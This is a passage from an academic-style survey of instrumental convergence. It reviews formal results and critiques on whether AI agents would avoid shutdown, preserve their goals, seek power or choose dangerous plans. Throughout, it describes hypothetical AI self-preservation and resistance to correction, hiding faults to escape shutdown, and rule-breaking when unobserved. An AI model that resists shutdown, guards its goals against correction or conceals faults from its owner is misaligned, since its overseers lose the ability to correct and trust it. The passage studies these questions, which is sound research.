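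Thorstad answers with an example about himself. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. The same is true if he could also blackmail or murder her, and values those outcomes at −150 and −500. A crime then has the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways to arrange his four values. This is three-quarters, the same proportion in which the robot stayed switched on, but nobody would conclude that Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal.

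Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They describe their result as what one should expect of an arbitrary reward function in the absence of other information, but we have a lot of other information about a system that people have trained. Tarsney likewise notes that a result gives only limited support to instrumental convergence if it depends on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment.

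Thorstad's example also has a weakness, because almost any training would settle the choice it describes. He argues that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral training to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But an operator might also tell a system to stop halfway through a useful task, when staying on would not obviously hurt anyone. Good values do not settle that case as clearly, and training might easily leave a system with either preference. We cannot infer from the permutations how likely each preference is. To answer the objection, a theorem would have to connect the permuted goals to the way people actually build systems.

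### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. They consider any procedure that uses a parameter, such as a reward function, to choose an outcome. A procedure is retargetable if changing the parameter can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" uses a simplified Pac-Man game with three endings: Pac-Man dies, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Suppose the endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in some order. A player that maximises utility chooses death in two of the six possible orders and fruit in the other four. A procedure that maximises nothing can also favour survival. For example, one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and lets Pac-Man die only if the number is 1 keeps him alive for five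 of the six numbers. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that chooses death for every parameter value, because that procedure is not retargetable.

The general theorem adds a ratio to the earlier results. Suppose that for every parameter setting that leads to death, one can find n rearrangements that lead to survival, and that no rearrangement appears twice. Then in each orbit, at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. For the robot at the junction, n is 3, because "off" can swap rewards with any of the three rooms.

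Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more capable learning algorithms will be more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to get past deadly traps to collect treasure. The DQN algorithm explores too poorly to learn how to leave the first room, whatever the rewards for the treasures elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better and can learn to reach those treasures, so changing the rewards can change where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that the same holds for real-world agents, which would have to be capable enough to carry out a power-seeking plan before any reward could train them to do it.

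Retargetability does not always lead to self-preservation, as another of their examples shows. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. A procedure that chooses based only on the final outcome will climb down for most reward functions, because the player has to stay alive to reach most outcomes. But a procedure that chooses based on the reward for the action itself will climb down in only one case out of five and die in the rest. Both procedures are retargetable, but they behave differently because the first ranks outcomes and the second ranks actions.

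This work answers the complaint that real systems are not optimal, but does much less to answer Thorstad. The word "most" still refers to permutations of a parameter, and developers do not choose a permutation at random. If the parameter is the training reward, there is also a gap between the reward developers set and the goal the system learns. Turner and Tadepalli speculate, but do not prove, that different rewards would produce different internal goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. They also list cases in which their results are not concerning, including an AI whose goals match human interests.

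### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training in the mathematics. They consider only the reward functions under which everything the agent did in training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both compatible with the training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

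The theorem concerns an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or do something else. Neither the shutdown state nor any other state it can now reach appeared in training. The agent's behaviour in training therefore puts no limits on the rewards of these states, so permuting those rewards in a compatible goal always gives another compatible goal. If the agent can reach n states it can revisit indefinitely, and is patient enough, it will avoid shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals. With three rooms to settle in, this bound is again three-quarters.

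Krakovna and Kramar's model makes shutdown less attractive than the junction example did. The robot in that example collected the reward for being off at every step, but an agent that shuts down in their model collects it only once. With a discount factor of 0.99, a room worth 1 at each step is worth about 100 in total, so the agent would prefer shutdown only if its single reward exceeded about 100. They also assume that no reward is negative, which rules out an agent that would shut down to escape something worse.

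This result comes closer to answering Thorstad than the others do, because training has already excluded many of the permuted goals. It still relies on the assumption that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar list this among the simplifying assumptions they would like future work to relax or test.

Their own example gives a reason to doubt it. If the CoinRun agent had drawn its rewards for unfamiliar states at random, it could have headed for any spot in the new level. Instead, it went to the end of the level, as it always had, because it had learned a simple rule about a feature that the old and new levels shared. Such a rule gives related rewards to related states, so shuffling the rewards among the new states will usually produce a goal that the agent was much less likely to learn. This does not make the agent safe, since it learned the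 wrong rule, and an agent whose goal is to reach the end of a level has a reason not to switch itself off on the way. But whether it avoids shutdown depends on which rule it learned, and n/(n + 1) is not the probability that it learned a rule that leads it to avoid shutdown.

Developers can also change the conditions the theorem requires. If they include shutdowns in training and reward the agent for accepting them, shutdown is no longer an unfamiliar state, and the compatible set no longer includes goals that would have made the agent resist in those episodes. How much this helps depends on whether the agent treats a later shutdown, with more at stake, as the same kind of event.

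## Which means stay common when goals are drawn at random

Most theorems about shutdown assume an agent that moves between states and adds up discounted rewards. Two philosophers, Gallow and Tarsney, have asked how much of instrumental convergence still holds without that assumption. Both suppose that an agent's final goals are drawn at random, and work out which options the agent would probably choose. Their conclusions differ less than they seem to, because they use some of the main terms differently.

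### An agent with unknown desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose final goals, or desires, are entirely unknown. He represents her desires as a utility function, which scores each way the world might turn out by how well it satisfies her. He specifies a decision by listing the available acts and the probability of each world given each act. Sia picks the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow asks whether any of the n available acts has a better than 1/n chance of being chosen. This is a low bar, since with ten acts, one with an 11% chance would pass.

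Gallow's random draw of Sia's desires meets three conditions. On average, no world satisfies her better than any other. Each world is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it. How much she likes some worlds is no guide to how much she likes the rest. Gallow doesn't also draw the decisions she faces at random, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face.

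Gallow also lets Sia care about how a result comes about. If she wants to calculate pi, she may prefer not to interrupt the calculation to repurpose humanity's atoms, and Gallow thinks a model should allow for this preference. He therefore focuses on what he calls grand-world decisions, in which two different acts can never lead to the same world.

If Sia has only two acts to choose from and nothing to decide afterwards, random desires make her equally likely to choose either one. Every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which the value she gives each world is flipped around the average, and this reverses her preference. So if her only decision is whether to seize a power station, she is as likely to seize it as not. With three or more acts the odds can differ, but in a grand-world decision with n acts, each act has a chance of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts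 and 12.5% for four.

### Leaving less to chance

Suppose Sia must choose one of three acts. The first leads to one outcome for sure, the second to one of two equally likely outcomes, and the third to one of four equally likely outcomes. If the strength of her desire for each outcome is drawn from the same bell curve, she picks the first act about 38% of the time, the second 33% and the third 29%. Gallow gives the same percentages in his own example.

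The difference arises from averaging. The expected utility of the four-way gamble is the average of four independent numbers, so high and low values tend to cancel out and leave it near the middle. The expected utility of a certain outcome depends on only one number, so it is more often very high or very low. This doesn't make the certain outcome more likely to be better than any one other option, but an option usually needs a high value to be better than both of the others. The wider spread also makes the certain outcome the most likely of the three to be the worst.

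Gallow measures how little an act A leaves to chance by

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia performs A. The three acts above score 1, 0.71 and 0.5. He proves that if Sia's desires come from a common bell curve, her chance of choosing an act rises with this score.

He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. Improving Sia's mind seems to leave more, since she can't know what she would choose with a better one. If she is a novel and disruptive agent, protecting her life may also leave more to chance than ending it. Exterminating humanity might make the future more predictable, but the outcome of an attempt would depend on how people responded, which is hard to foresee.

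The bias is also small in absolute terms. Gallow compares it to people's preference for round numbers. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

### Keeping choices for later

Gallow's other two biases appear when one decision leads to another. Suppose Sia can have one of five prizes, offered one per day. Each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. She must take the last prize if she gets that far. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

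Gallow considers two theories of rational choice. A *resolute* agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and four of the five plans begin with waiting. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what she will choose later before deciding what to do now. She compares the first prize with the best of the other four, and usually waits because the first prize is seldom better. Both kinds of agent wait equally often in this game, but Gallow warns that the bias may differ in size between them in other cases.

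The bias towards preserving desires works in much the same way. Suppose Sia will soon choose between *a* and *b*, but could first alter her desires so that she will choose *a*. If she alters them, she gets *a* with new desires. If she keeps them, she can choose either *a* or *b* with her old desires. If each of these three results is equally likely to be the one she now likes best, she keeps her desires in two cases out of three. Gallow claims only that the probability of her keeping them is above one half in this decision, and expects the same to hold in many others.

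Keeping a goal is not always a good way to achieve it. In one of his examples, Sia's only goal is to push the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible, but pushing it changes her goal to pushing the right-hand one. She can keep her original goal only by never pushing the left-hand button.

### No general bias towards staying alive

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that the bias towards later choices need not favour survival, even though a system that is off makes no more choices. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play a round that has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again.

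If the game allows at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with a round of roulette. A resolute Sia who is equally likely to adopt any plan therefore has a 10 in 11 chance of playing the first round, even though someone who plays all ten has only a 16% chance of surviving. The bias comes from the number of choices she might face later, however likely she is to die before reaching them.

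Gallow stipulates that the plans are equally likely. Without that stipulation, the bias towards leaving less to chance would raise the odds of the safe option, which involves no risk. The example still shows that valuing later choices is different from valuing survival. For similar reasons, he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or technology, although in a particular decision acquiring them might lead to more choices than the alternatives.

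Sia, whose goals are drawn at random, is as likely to want to die as to want to live. This is not true of a system built to do a job, such as Omohundro's chess robot, because it usually has to keep running to achieve its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, bases its argument about survival on this fact and not on random goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival may still not serve the system's final goals taken together. A system that wants both to compute pi and to obey its operator will compute fewer digits if it switches itself off on request, but it may gain more by obeying than it loses.

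### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, in which some forks are the agent's choices, others are chance events, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each of its choices. Each strategy produces a lottery, meaning a probability for every final outcome. The wider the set of lotteries an agent can still reach from a given point in the tree, the more power it has at that point.

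Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In a weak position, each has a probability of 1/3 whatever the agent does. In a strong position, the agent can raise any one of them to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/4 each. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 gets an expected utility of 0.5 from the weak position and 0.625 from the strong one.

Tarsney makes the disputed assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. He also assumes that its utility function is drawn at random under three conditions: swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is, no range of utility functions is excluded in advance, and the agent almost certainly doesn't value every outcome equally. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, or that high values are as common as low ones.

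He then defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two positions, one of which ranks higher on some measure. Convergence is *weak* if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other, *strict* if it is more likely to, and *absolute* if it does so with probability 1. Each definition requires its condition to hold for every way of drawing utilities that meets his three conditions.

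| Notion of power | A position gives more power than another if its set of lotteries | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | contains all of the other's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | extends beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | contains all of the other's lotteries, once outcomes trade places, and at least one more | Weak |
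| Permuted interiority | extends beyond the other's in every direction, once outcomes trade places | Strict |

With inclusion, some agents value the extra lotteries more, while the rest are indifferent and choose between the two positions at random. A random agent therefore picks the more powerful position more than half the time, but not always. With interiority, it always picks the more powerful position because, whatever it values, it can move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, as the strong position above illustrates.

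These two notions apply only when an agent gives up nothing by choosing the more powerful position, which is almost never true of real choices. The permuted versions compare how much control an agent has, regardless of which outcomes it controls, so a choice between tea and coffee gives it as much power as a choice between chess and tennis.

This broader comparison weakens the results. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes X, Y and Z probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the probabilities of X and Y turns the lottery from going up into the first of the two available from going down, so going down confers more power in the sense of permuted inclusion. Z has the same probability in all three lotteries, so the choice depends only on whether the agent prefers X or Y. Agents that prefer X go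 up and agents that prefer Y go down, so an agent with randomly drawn goals is equally likely to do either. The additional lottery, (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

Permuted interiority restores strict convergence, but not absolute convergence. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, X, Y and Z. One position gives an agent an 80% chance of X and a 10% chance of each of the others, and lets it shift these probabilities slightly in any direction. A second position gives it a fixed 80% chance of Y and a 10% chance of each of the others. More agents will choose the first position than the second, but an agent that cares only about Y will choose the second.

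### What this implies for Bostrom's list

Tarsney argues that his results partly support several of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, including survival. A dead agent has only one lottery available, the one that results from doing nothing. If a living agent could get the same lottery by staying idle, survival would give it at least as much power as death, and usually more.

Free information cannot reduce an agent's options either, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. The mathematician I. J. Good proved the related result that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser. Money, energy and computing power might widen an agent's options whatever its goal, which would make them absolutely convergent. Tarsney considers that link more tenuous, because it assumes these resources help with every goal.

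The results also imply that any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes would risk the worst outcome, at some probability, to reach a position that is better in every direction. How much risk it would accept depends on its utilities. Suppose the agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 is in the weak position, which is worth 0.5 to it. It can try to move to the strong position, worth 0.625, but if it fails it gets the worst outcome, worth 0. It should try if the probability of failure is below 20%.

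### No complete ranking by power

Many pairs of positions remain unranked under all four notions. Tarsney proves that, when there are three or more possible outcomes, no complete ranking can predict a random agent's choices in the way his definitions require. That includes any ranking by a power score, such as the average of the highest probabilities with which the agent could bring about each possible event.

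Option A lets the agent remove one outcome and leaves the other three with probabilities of 1/3 each. Option B lets it raise one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers A, because removing the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1. Under B, the bad outcome would still have a probability of 1/6, so the agent would get 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 prefers B, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3.

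Tarsney calls these agents "easy to please" and "hard to please". The easily pleased agent wants protection against the one result it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent wants to promote the one result it likes. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, the agent prefers A exactly when its utilities for the two middle outcomes add up to more than 1. If the utilities are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, both options are worth 2/3.

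A random agent would almost certainly choose A if nearly all agents were easy to please, and B if nearly all were hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow populations arbitrarily close to either extreme, so neither option can be ranked above the other for every population they allow. To predict the choice, we need to know something about where the agents' goals come from.

### The exception for nearly absolute power

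The gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent that could gain almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has a higher expected utility, since an agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome. Real agents could at most get close to this, but near-absolute power is worth nearly as much, because losing a little control lowers expected utility only slightly. Carlsmith's inequality implies that an agent might still not seek such power if its best alternative was good enough or the attempt required too great a sacrifice.

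Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many rivals, where even the strongest agent cannot hope for anything like absolute power. In that world, seeking power is usually dangerous and may rule out other good things, such as a quiet private life. Positions will often be unranked, and instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting what agents do. The predictive value of his results therefore depends partly on whether one system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

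One agent can have power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but would all defer to anyone who asked for something else. Each of them has absolute power over the order. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves open when seeking power would lead an agent to disempower others.

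He also leaves open how the results change if agents care about their own actions. A strong enough dislike of seeking power could outweigh any advantage of doing so, so no goal would be absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about an agent, a dislike of seeking power seems no more likely than a liking for it, so the weaker forms of convergence might still hold. Designers could make the dislike much more likely than the liking, though.

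### Do agents have reason to keep their goals?

Tarsney's agents are certain that their utilities will never change, so his results don't address goal preservation. Gallow considers it the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require goal preservation.

They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. The argument for instrumental convergence uses only means-rationality, since it allows a superintelligence to have almost any final goal. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it can do everything the goal requires until the change, and after that it no longer has the goal.

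Their argument fits a common view in philosophy that rationality forbids only a combination of attitudes. Someone who intends to swim in a race and believes she must register for it, but does not intend to register, is irrational. She can fix this by registering or by giving up the race.

Critics responded in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an online discussion Southan opened about the paper. One adapted an example from the paper, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. According to Southan and his co-authors, she would not be irrational to leave the button unpressed, because she no longer wants a blue wall by the time the painting stops.

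The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that pressing the button is necessary for that. The paper already answers this "delay objection" by arguing that means-rationality permits an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure occurs. The critic responded that means-irrationality is not taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent still has the goal when it fails to achieve it.

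Other commenters made the point using utility functions. Suppose a system makes ten paperclips a day and can change its goal so that it bakes ten cakes a day from tomorrow. If it values both days by its present goal, keeping that goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 10. If it values each day by the goal it will have on that day, both options are worth 20, and it would score even higher by adopting a trivially easy goal. One commenter noted that Tom Everitt and colleagues had already concluded that an agent resists changes to its goal if it evaluates the future by its current one.

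Southan denied that his argument assumed either method of valuation. He claimed only that we can't infer from instrumental rationality alone that AI systems will protect their goals. Preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and the paper does not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. He found it plausible that people will build systems that protect their goals for other reasons, for instance because the systems resemble humans or today's models.

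The critics have the stronger case about expected-utility maximisers, at least those that care about the future beyond the next step. Such an agent uses its present utilities to rank whole futures, including those in which its goals have changed. Gallow's Sia does this, so the timing problem does not affect her bias towards keeping her desires. But ranking futures this way is a further assumption, beyond taking the necessary means to whatever goals one has at the time. The timing problem shows that goal preservation depends on this assumption, which a system could fail to satisfy while still pursuing each of its goals competently.

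### Where Gallow and Tarsney disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement about power is about what the word means. Gallow denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards acquiring power in any natural sense. For Tarsney, an agent that keeps more lotteries available has more power by definition, so he would often describe Gallow's bias as a tendency to seek power. Gallow objects that a longer menu of options can be a burden, since it takes more time to consider and may make others resentful. Tarsney's framework can accommodate this by counting the delay or resentment as part of the outcome, in which case the longer menu no longer contains everything the shorter one offered.

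Gallow's even odds between two acts are also compatible with Tarsney's result that agents always choose some kinds of power. The even odds apply when nothing remains to be decided after the act. Each act then leads to a single lottery, and neither gives more power than the other under any of Tarsney's four notions. When an act leads to further choices, Gallow finds a bias too.

Gallow and Tarsney view options A and B differently because they mean different things by not knowing an agent's goals. Gallow's random draw makes high utilities as common as low ones, so easily pleased agents are as common as those that are hard to please. If an agent drawn this way cared only about the final outcome, it would be equally likely to choose A or B. Tarsney doesn't assume that balance, and so can't give odds.

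Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival. Tarsney argues that survival gives an agent more power, but he assumes that a living agent can stay idle and get exactly what it would get by dying, which he admits is an idealisation. In Gallow's grand-world decisions, being idle and being dead are different results, and Sia may care which one she gets. A living agent then cannot get everything a dead one would, so Tarsney's argument no longer supports his conclusion.

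For a goal such as computing pi, Tarsney's simplification is reasonable, since an idle computer and a switched-off one produce the same digits. The simplification would be wrong for a system trained to want to be off once its task is done. Gallow thinks it will take careful empirical work to find out which desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

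## Whether the argument reads human psychology into machines

Gallow and Tarsney draw an agent's goals at random because nobody knows what a future system's goals will be. Many critics think that people who fear AI instead project their own motives onto it. On this view, fear of death and the wish to dominate come from natural selection, so we have no reason to expect them in a machine that didn't evolve that way.

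### Where the wish to survive comes from

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun make this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our primate ancestors, whose cleverness helped them gain status and reproduce. In their view, intelligence alone doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They cite Asian elephants as evidence. The females live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. The two sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain the fighting.

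The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), complains that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Like Bostrom, he treats a system's goals as separate from its intelligence. He later remarked that women are a highly advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. The philosopher Maarten Boudry repeats this remark in an essay for Human Progress, but concedes in a footnote that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and resist people who try to change their goals. Pinker's example therefore counts against a link between intelligence and domination, but not against the first two items on Bostrom's list, self-preservation and resistance to having one's goals changed.

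Boudry's essay also offers an evolutionary explanation of those two items. He begins with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills members of its crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it, and then pleads with the survivor who is removing its memory. Boudry thinks the scene seems natural because, until recently, every goal-directed agent we knew had evolved. An animal almost always has to stay alive to reproduce, so its other goals evolved around survival, with a few exceptions such as the honeybee's suicidal sting. People also evolved to resist anyone who tries to replace their goals for personal gain. Boudry thinks that when we see a clever machine, we assume its goals are arranged in the same way.

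Some popular warnings do make the mistake of reading human psychology into machines. At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that four billion years of evolution show that anything that wants to survive learns to lie (Quanta Magazine, *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, 2026). He added that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. His premise is about organisms, and he gives no reason why software should follow the same pattern.

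Omohundro and Bostrom give a reason for machines to protect themselves that doesn't involve evolution. Boudry himself presents their argument as requiring no malice or emotion, and quotes Stuart Russell's summary of it: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Natural selection produces agents that avoid death, but planning could too. The two would produce different behaviour. A person usually still wants to live after finishing a task, whereas a robot that protected itself only to fetch coffee would have no reason to do so after delivering it.

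### What counts as a goal

Boudry's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the convergence argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". A chess program has the goal of checkmate in the sense that we can predict its moves by assuming it wants to win. But this goal covers only one game, or even one move, and no chess program resists being switched off just before it delivers mate. Human goals, by contrast, persist from one situation to the next. It is easy to agree that a program has a goal in the first sense and then draw conclusions that follow only from the second.

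Means-end reasoning needs no emotion, but that doesn't answer this objection. It explains how a system could guard its power supply without being afraid, but it assumes that the system's goal extends beyond its current task and that its model of the world includes the power supply. These are the argument's first two premises, and a chess program satisfies neither because, like AlphaGo, it models only the board. Omohundro's chess robot satisfies both, but it is hypothetical. The difference between the two machines is easy to overlook because both have "the goal of winning at chess".

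However, neither premise requires a system to be like an animal. Suppose a company asks a system to increase its sales over the next year, and the system can predict what would happen to sales if a manager cancelled the project in March. The system then has the kind of goal the argument needs, although nothing in its history resembles natural selection. Boudry is right that intelligence doesn't guarantee such a goal, but people may have commercial reasons to build systems with one.

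He replies that developers should make every goal conditional, so that a system pursues it only while running and always subject to further instructions. They could also cut its reward to zero if it ever resisted shutdown. This advice supports a prediction only if developers follow it and it works. The zero-reward rule, for example, depends on what counts as resistance. A coffee robot would gain nothing by blocking its off switch, but it could still earn its full reward by hiding a fault that would have led its owner to switch it off, unless the rule also covered hiding faults.

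Boudry makes an exception for systems that evolve, and would expect a robust drive to survive if AI systems competed, without human supervision, for the chance to copy themselves. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper he co-wrote, disputes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's claim that competition between developers already amounts to natural selection. It compares current development to the domestication of animals, since people decide which systems to keep and prefer obliging ones. Boudry's main worry is that a self-replicating system might escape and "go feral", after which selection would favour the systems that were hardest to switch off.

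### Whether the danger lies in the plans

Some defenders of the argument try to avoid the question of what machines are like. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2023), Rob Bensinger argues that the danger lies in plans themselves, meaning sequences of actions that push the world towards some state that is very hard to reach. His example is a state in which someone has invented fast whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of an entire brain.

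Bensinger imagines choosing a random plan from all the plans that anyone could write down, with the odds weighted by length. Suppose we know only that the plan would succeed in producing whole-brain emulation. He thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons:

- A task this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things.
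- A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats.
- People are potential threats, and their bodies, food and air are resources.

Bensinger thinks anthropomorphism leads people to underestimate the danger of AI, because nearly all the impressive plans they have seen came from other people, who share many of their values and habits of thought. He expects current methods to produce AI plans that are more like random plans than like those of a civilisation of human geniuses.

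Turner, whose theorems concern shutdown and power, rejects the claim that plans could be dangerous independently of the system that chooses them. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he imagines standing in the middle of a long hallway with only a few minutes to spare. A one-way door at one end leads to a room of apples, and one at the other end leads to a room of bananas. The building prevents him from eating both, whatever he wants and however well he plans, but it doesn't determine whether he goes for the apples, the bananas or neither and stays where he is.

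By "AI psychology" Turner means anything that affects how a system computes its next action, so even a chess program has one. A commenter objected that the word suggests a human-like mind, and Turner agreed that it has flaws but kept it. His point is that any prediction about an AI's plans assumes some rule *f* for choosing among them. When people say that the danger lies in the task, he thinks they are assuming the rule

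*f*(Plans) = argmax SuccessProbability(*p*), over all *p* in Plans

which selects the plan *p* with the highest probability of success, regardless of its other effects.

A system could use a different rule, such as choosing the most promising plan that is also safe. Turner calls the resulting loss in the probability of success the "alignment tax". If the most promising plan overall has a 90% chance of success but would kill people, and the best safe plan has an 80% chance, the tax is ten percentage points. The size of the tax depends on which plans would work in the world, but whether the system accepts this loss depends on its selection rule. If a safe plan also had a 90% chance, the tax would be zero and any danger would come from the rule. If no safe plan could succeed at all, as with a task like torturing everyone forever, the danger would lie in the task itself.

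Turner also thinks Bensinger uses the wrong name for his argument. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most *goals*, whereas Bensinger's claim is about most *plans* that achieve a single hard goal, which Turner calls "success-conditioned convergence". One could be true without the other. For example, most ways of inventing whole-brain emulation might be dangerous even if most goals gave an agent no reason to attempt anything so difficult. Both claims require assumptions about psychology, because "most plans" has no definite meaning until someone says how likely each plan is. One option is to weight plans by length, but a system that hated lying would choose from a different distribution.

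### Gas particles and safety filters

A commenter on Turner's essay accepted all this but doubted that it mattered much, and drew an analogy to two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. A person who closes the door will not trap more than 55% of the particles on the left, because very few arrangements have that many there. With 1,000 particles, fewer than one arrangement in a thousand does, and the fraction is far smaller with as many particles as a real container holds. In principle, a device could track the particles and work the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction, but nobody would mention this device when explaining why an ordinary person failed. Similarly, "most successful plans kill people" might be a good explanation of why a real AI project went wrong, even though a different rule for selecting plans could have prevented the failure.

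The commenter claimed only that Turner hadn't shown that AI is unlike the gas. One difference is that developers try to influence which plans their systems choose, while a person closing a door doesn't try to sort the particles. The question is how well developers succeed, and the proportion of dangerous plans matters more to that than Turner's hallway example suggests.

Suppose that 99 out of every 100 successful plans are dangerous, and that a system draws plans at random until one passes a safety check. With a perfect check, it always ends up with a safe plan, after an average of 100 draws. Now suppose the check approves every safe plan and one in every 100 dangerous ones. Out of 10,000 plans, it approves all 100 safe ones and about 99 of the 9,900 dangerous ones, so roughly half of the approved plans are dangerous. The selection rule makes a huge difference, as Turner argues, but a check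 that catches 99% of dangerous plans is still not nearly enough if they are this common.

Turner allows that a weaker claim than Bensinger's may be true, namely that training a system very hard for success might by default produce a rule that selects dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. This claim is about the effects of training, so a survey of possible plans could not establish it alone.

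### What holds human strategists back

The critics say the convergence argument portrays machines as too much like us. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that he thinks people usually make a different mistake in assuming that a machine would have our restraints. Byrnes expects future AI systems to be ruthless, and he wanted to explain why most people are not.

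Byrnes attributes this to a part of the human brain's reward function that he calls Approval Reward. He says it makes us feel good when someone we are dealing with is pleased and bad when they are displeased, even if we only imagine what our friends or heroes would think. People therefore take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. Byrnes contrasts them with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want its owner to *notice* it following the rules, which would leave it free to break them when the owner isn't looking.

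Approval also changes how people plan. Byrnes thinks that someone who saves for three months to buy a car is usually rewarded at once, because she feels proud of her plan and tells her friends about it. He doubts that people decide by weighing the car's discounted value against what they give up. In a model that works that way, with a daily discount factor of 0.99, the car counts for about 40% of its full value on the first day. A machine might save the same money purely to get the car. It would then make the same choice as the person by different reasoning, and the two would choose differently if the best way to get the car was one that her friends would despise.

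People often welcome changes in their own values. Byrnes attributes this to our desire for approval, since we tend to endorse desires that would impress the people we admire. He expects an agent without Approval Reward to protect its goals from change, for the reason Omohundro and Bostrom gave. If he is right, an agent that firmly protected its goals would be less like a person than one that let them change.

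Byrnes's account of the brain is speculative, since he traces these rewards to groups of cells whose role is still a hypothesis, and he admits that nobody has worked out the details. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that something other than calculation restrains most people, and Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is good evidence for that. Critics who use such examples to show that agents rarely seek power to extremes are also relying on human psychology.

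Byrnes and Pinker can both be right. According to Byrnes, Approval Reward also makes people seek credit and status, so a machine without it might lack some of our ambition as well as our conscience. Whether it sought power would then depend on its goals and whether power would help achieve them.

### Motives learned from text

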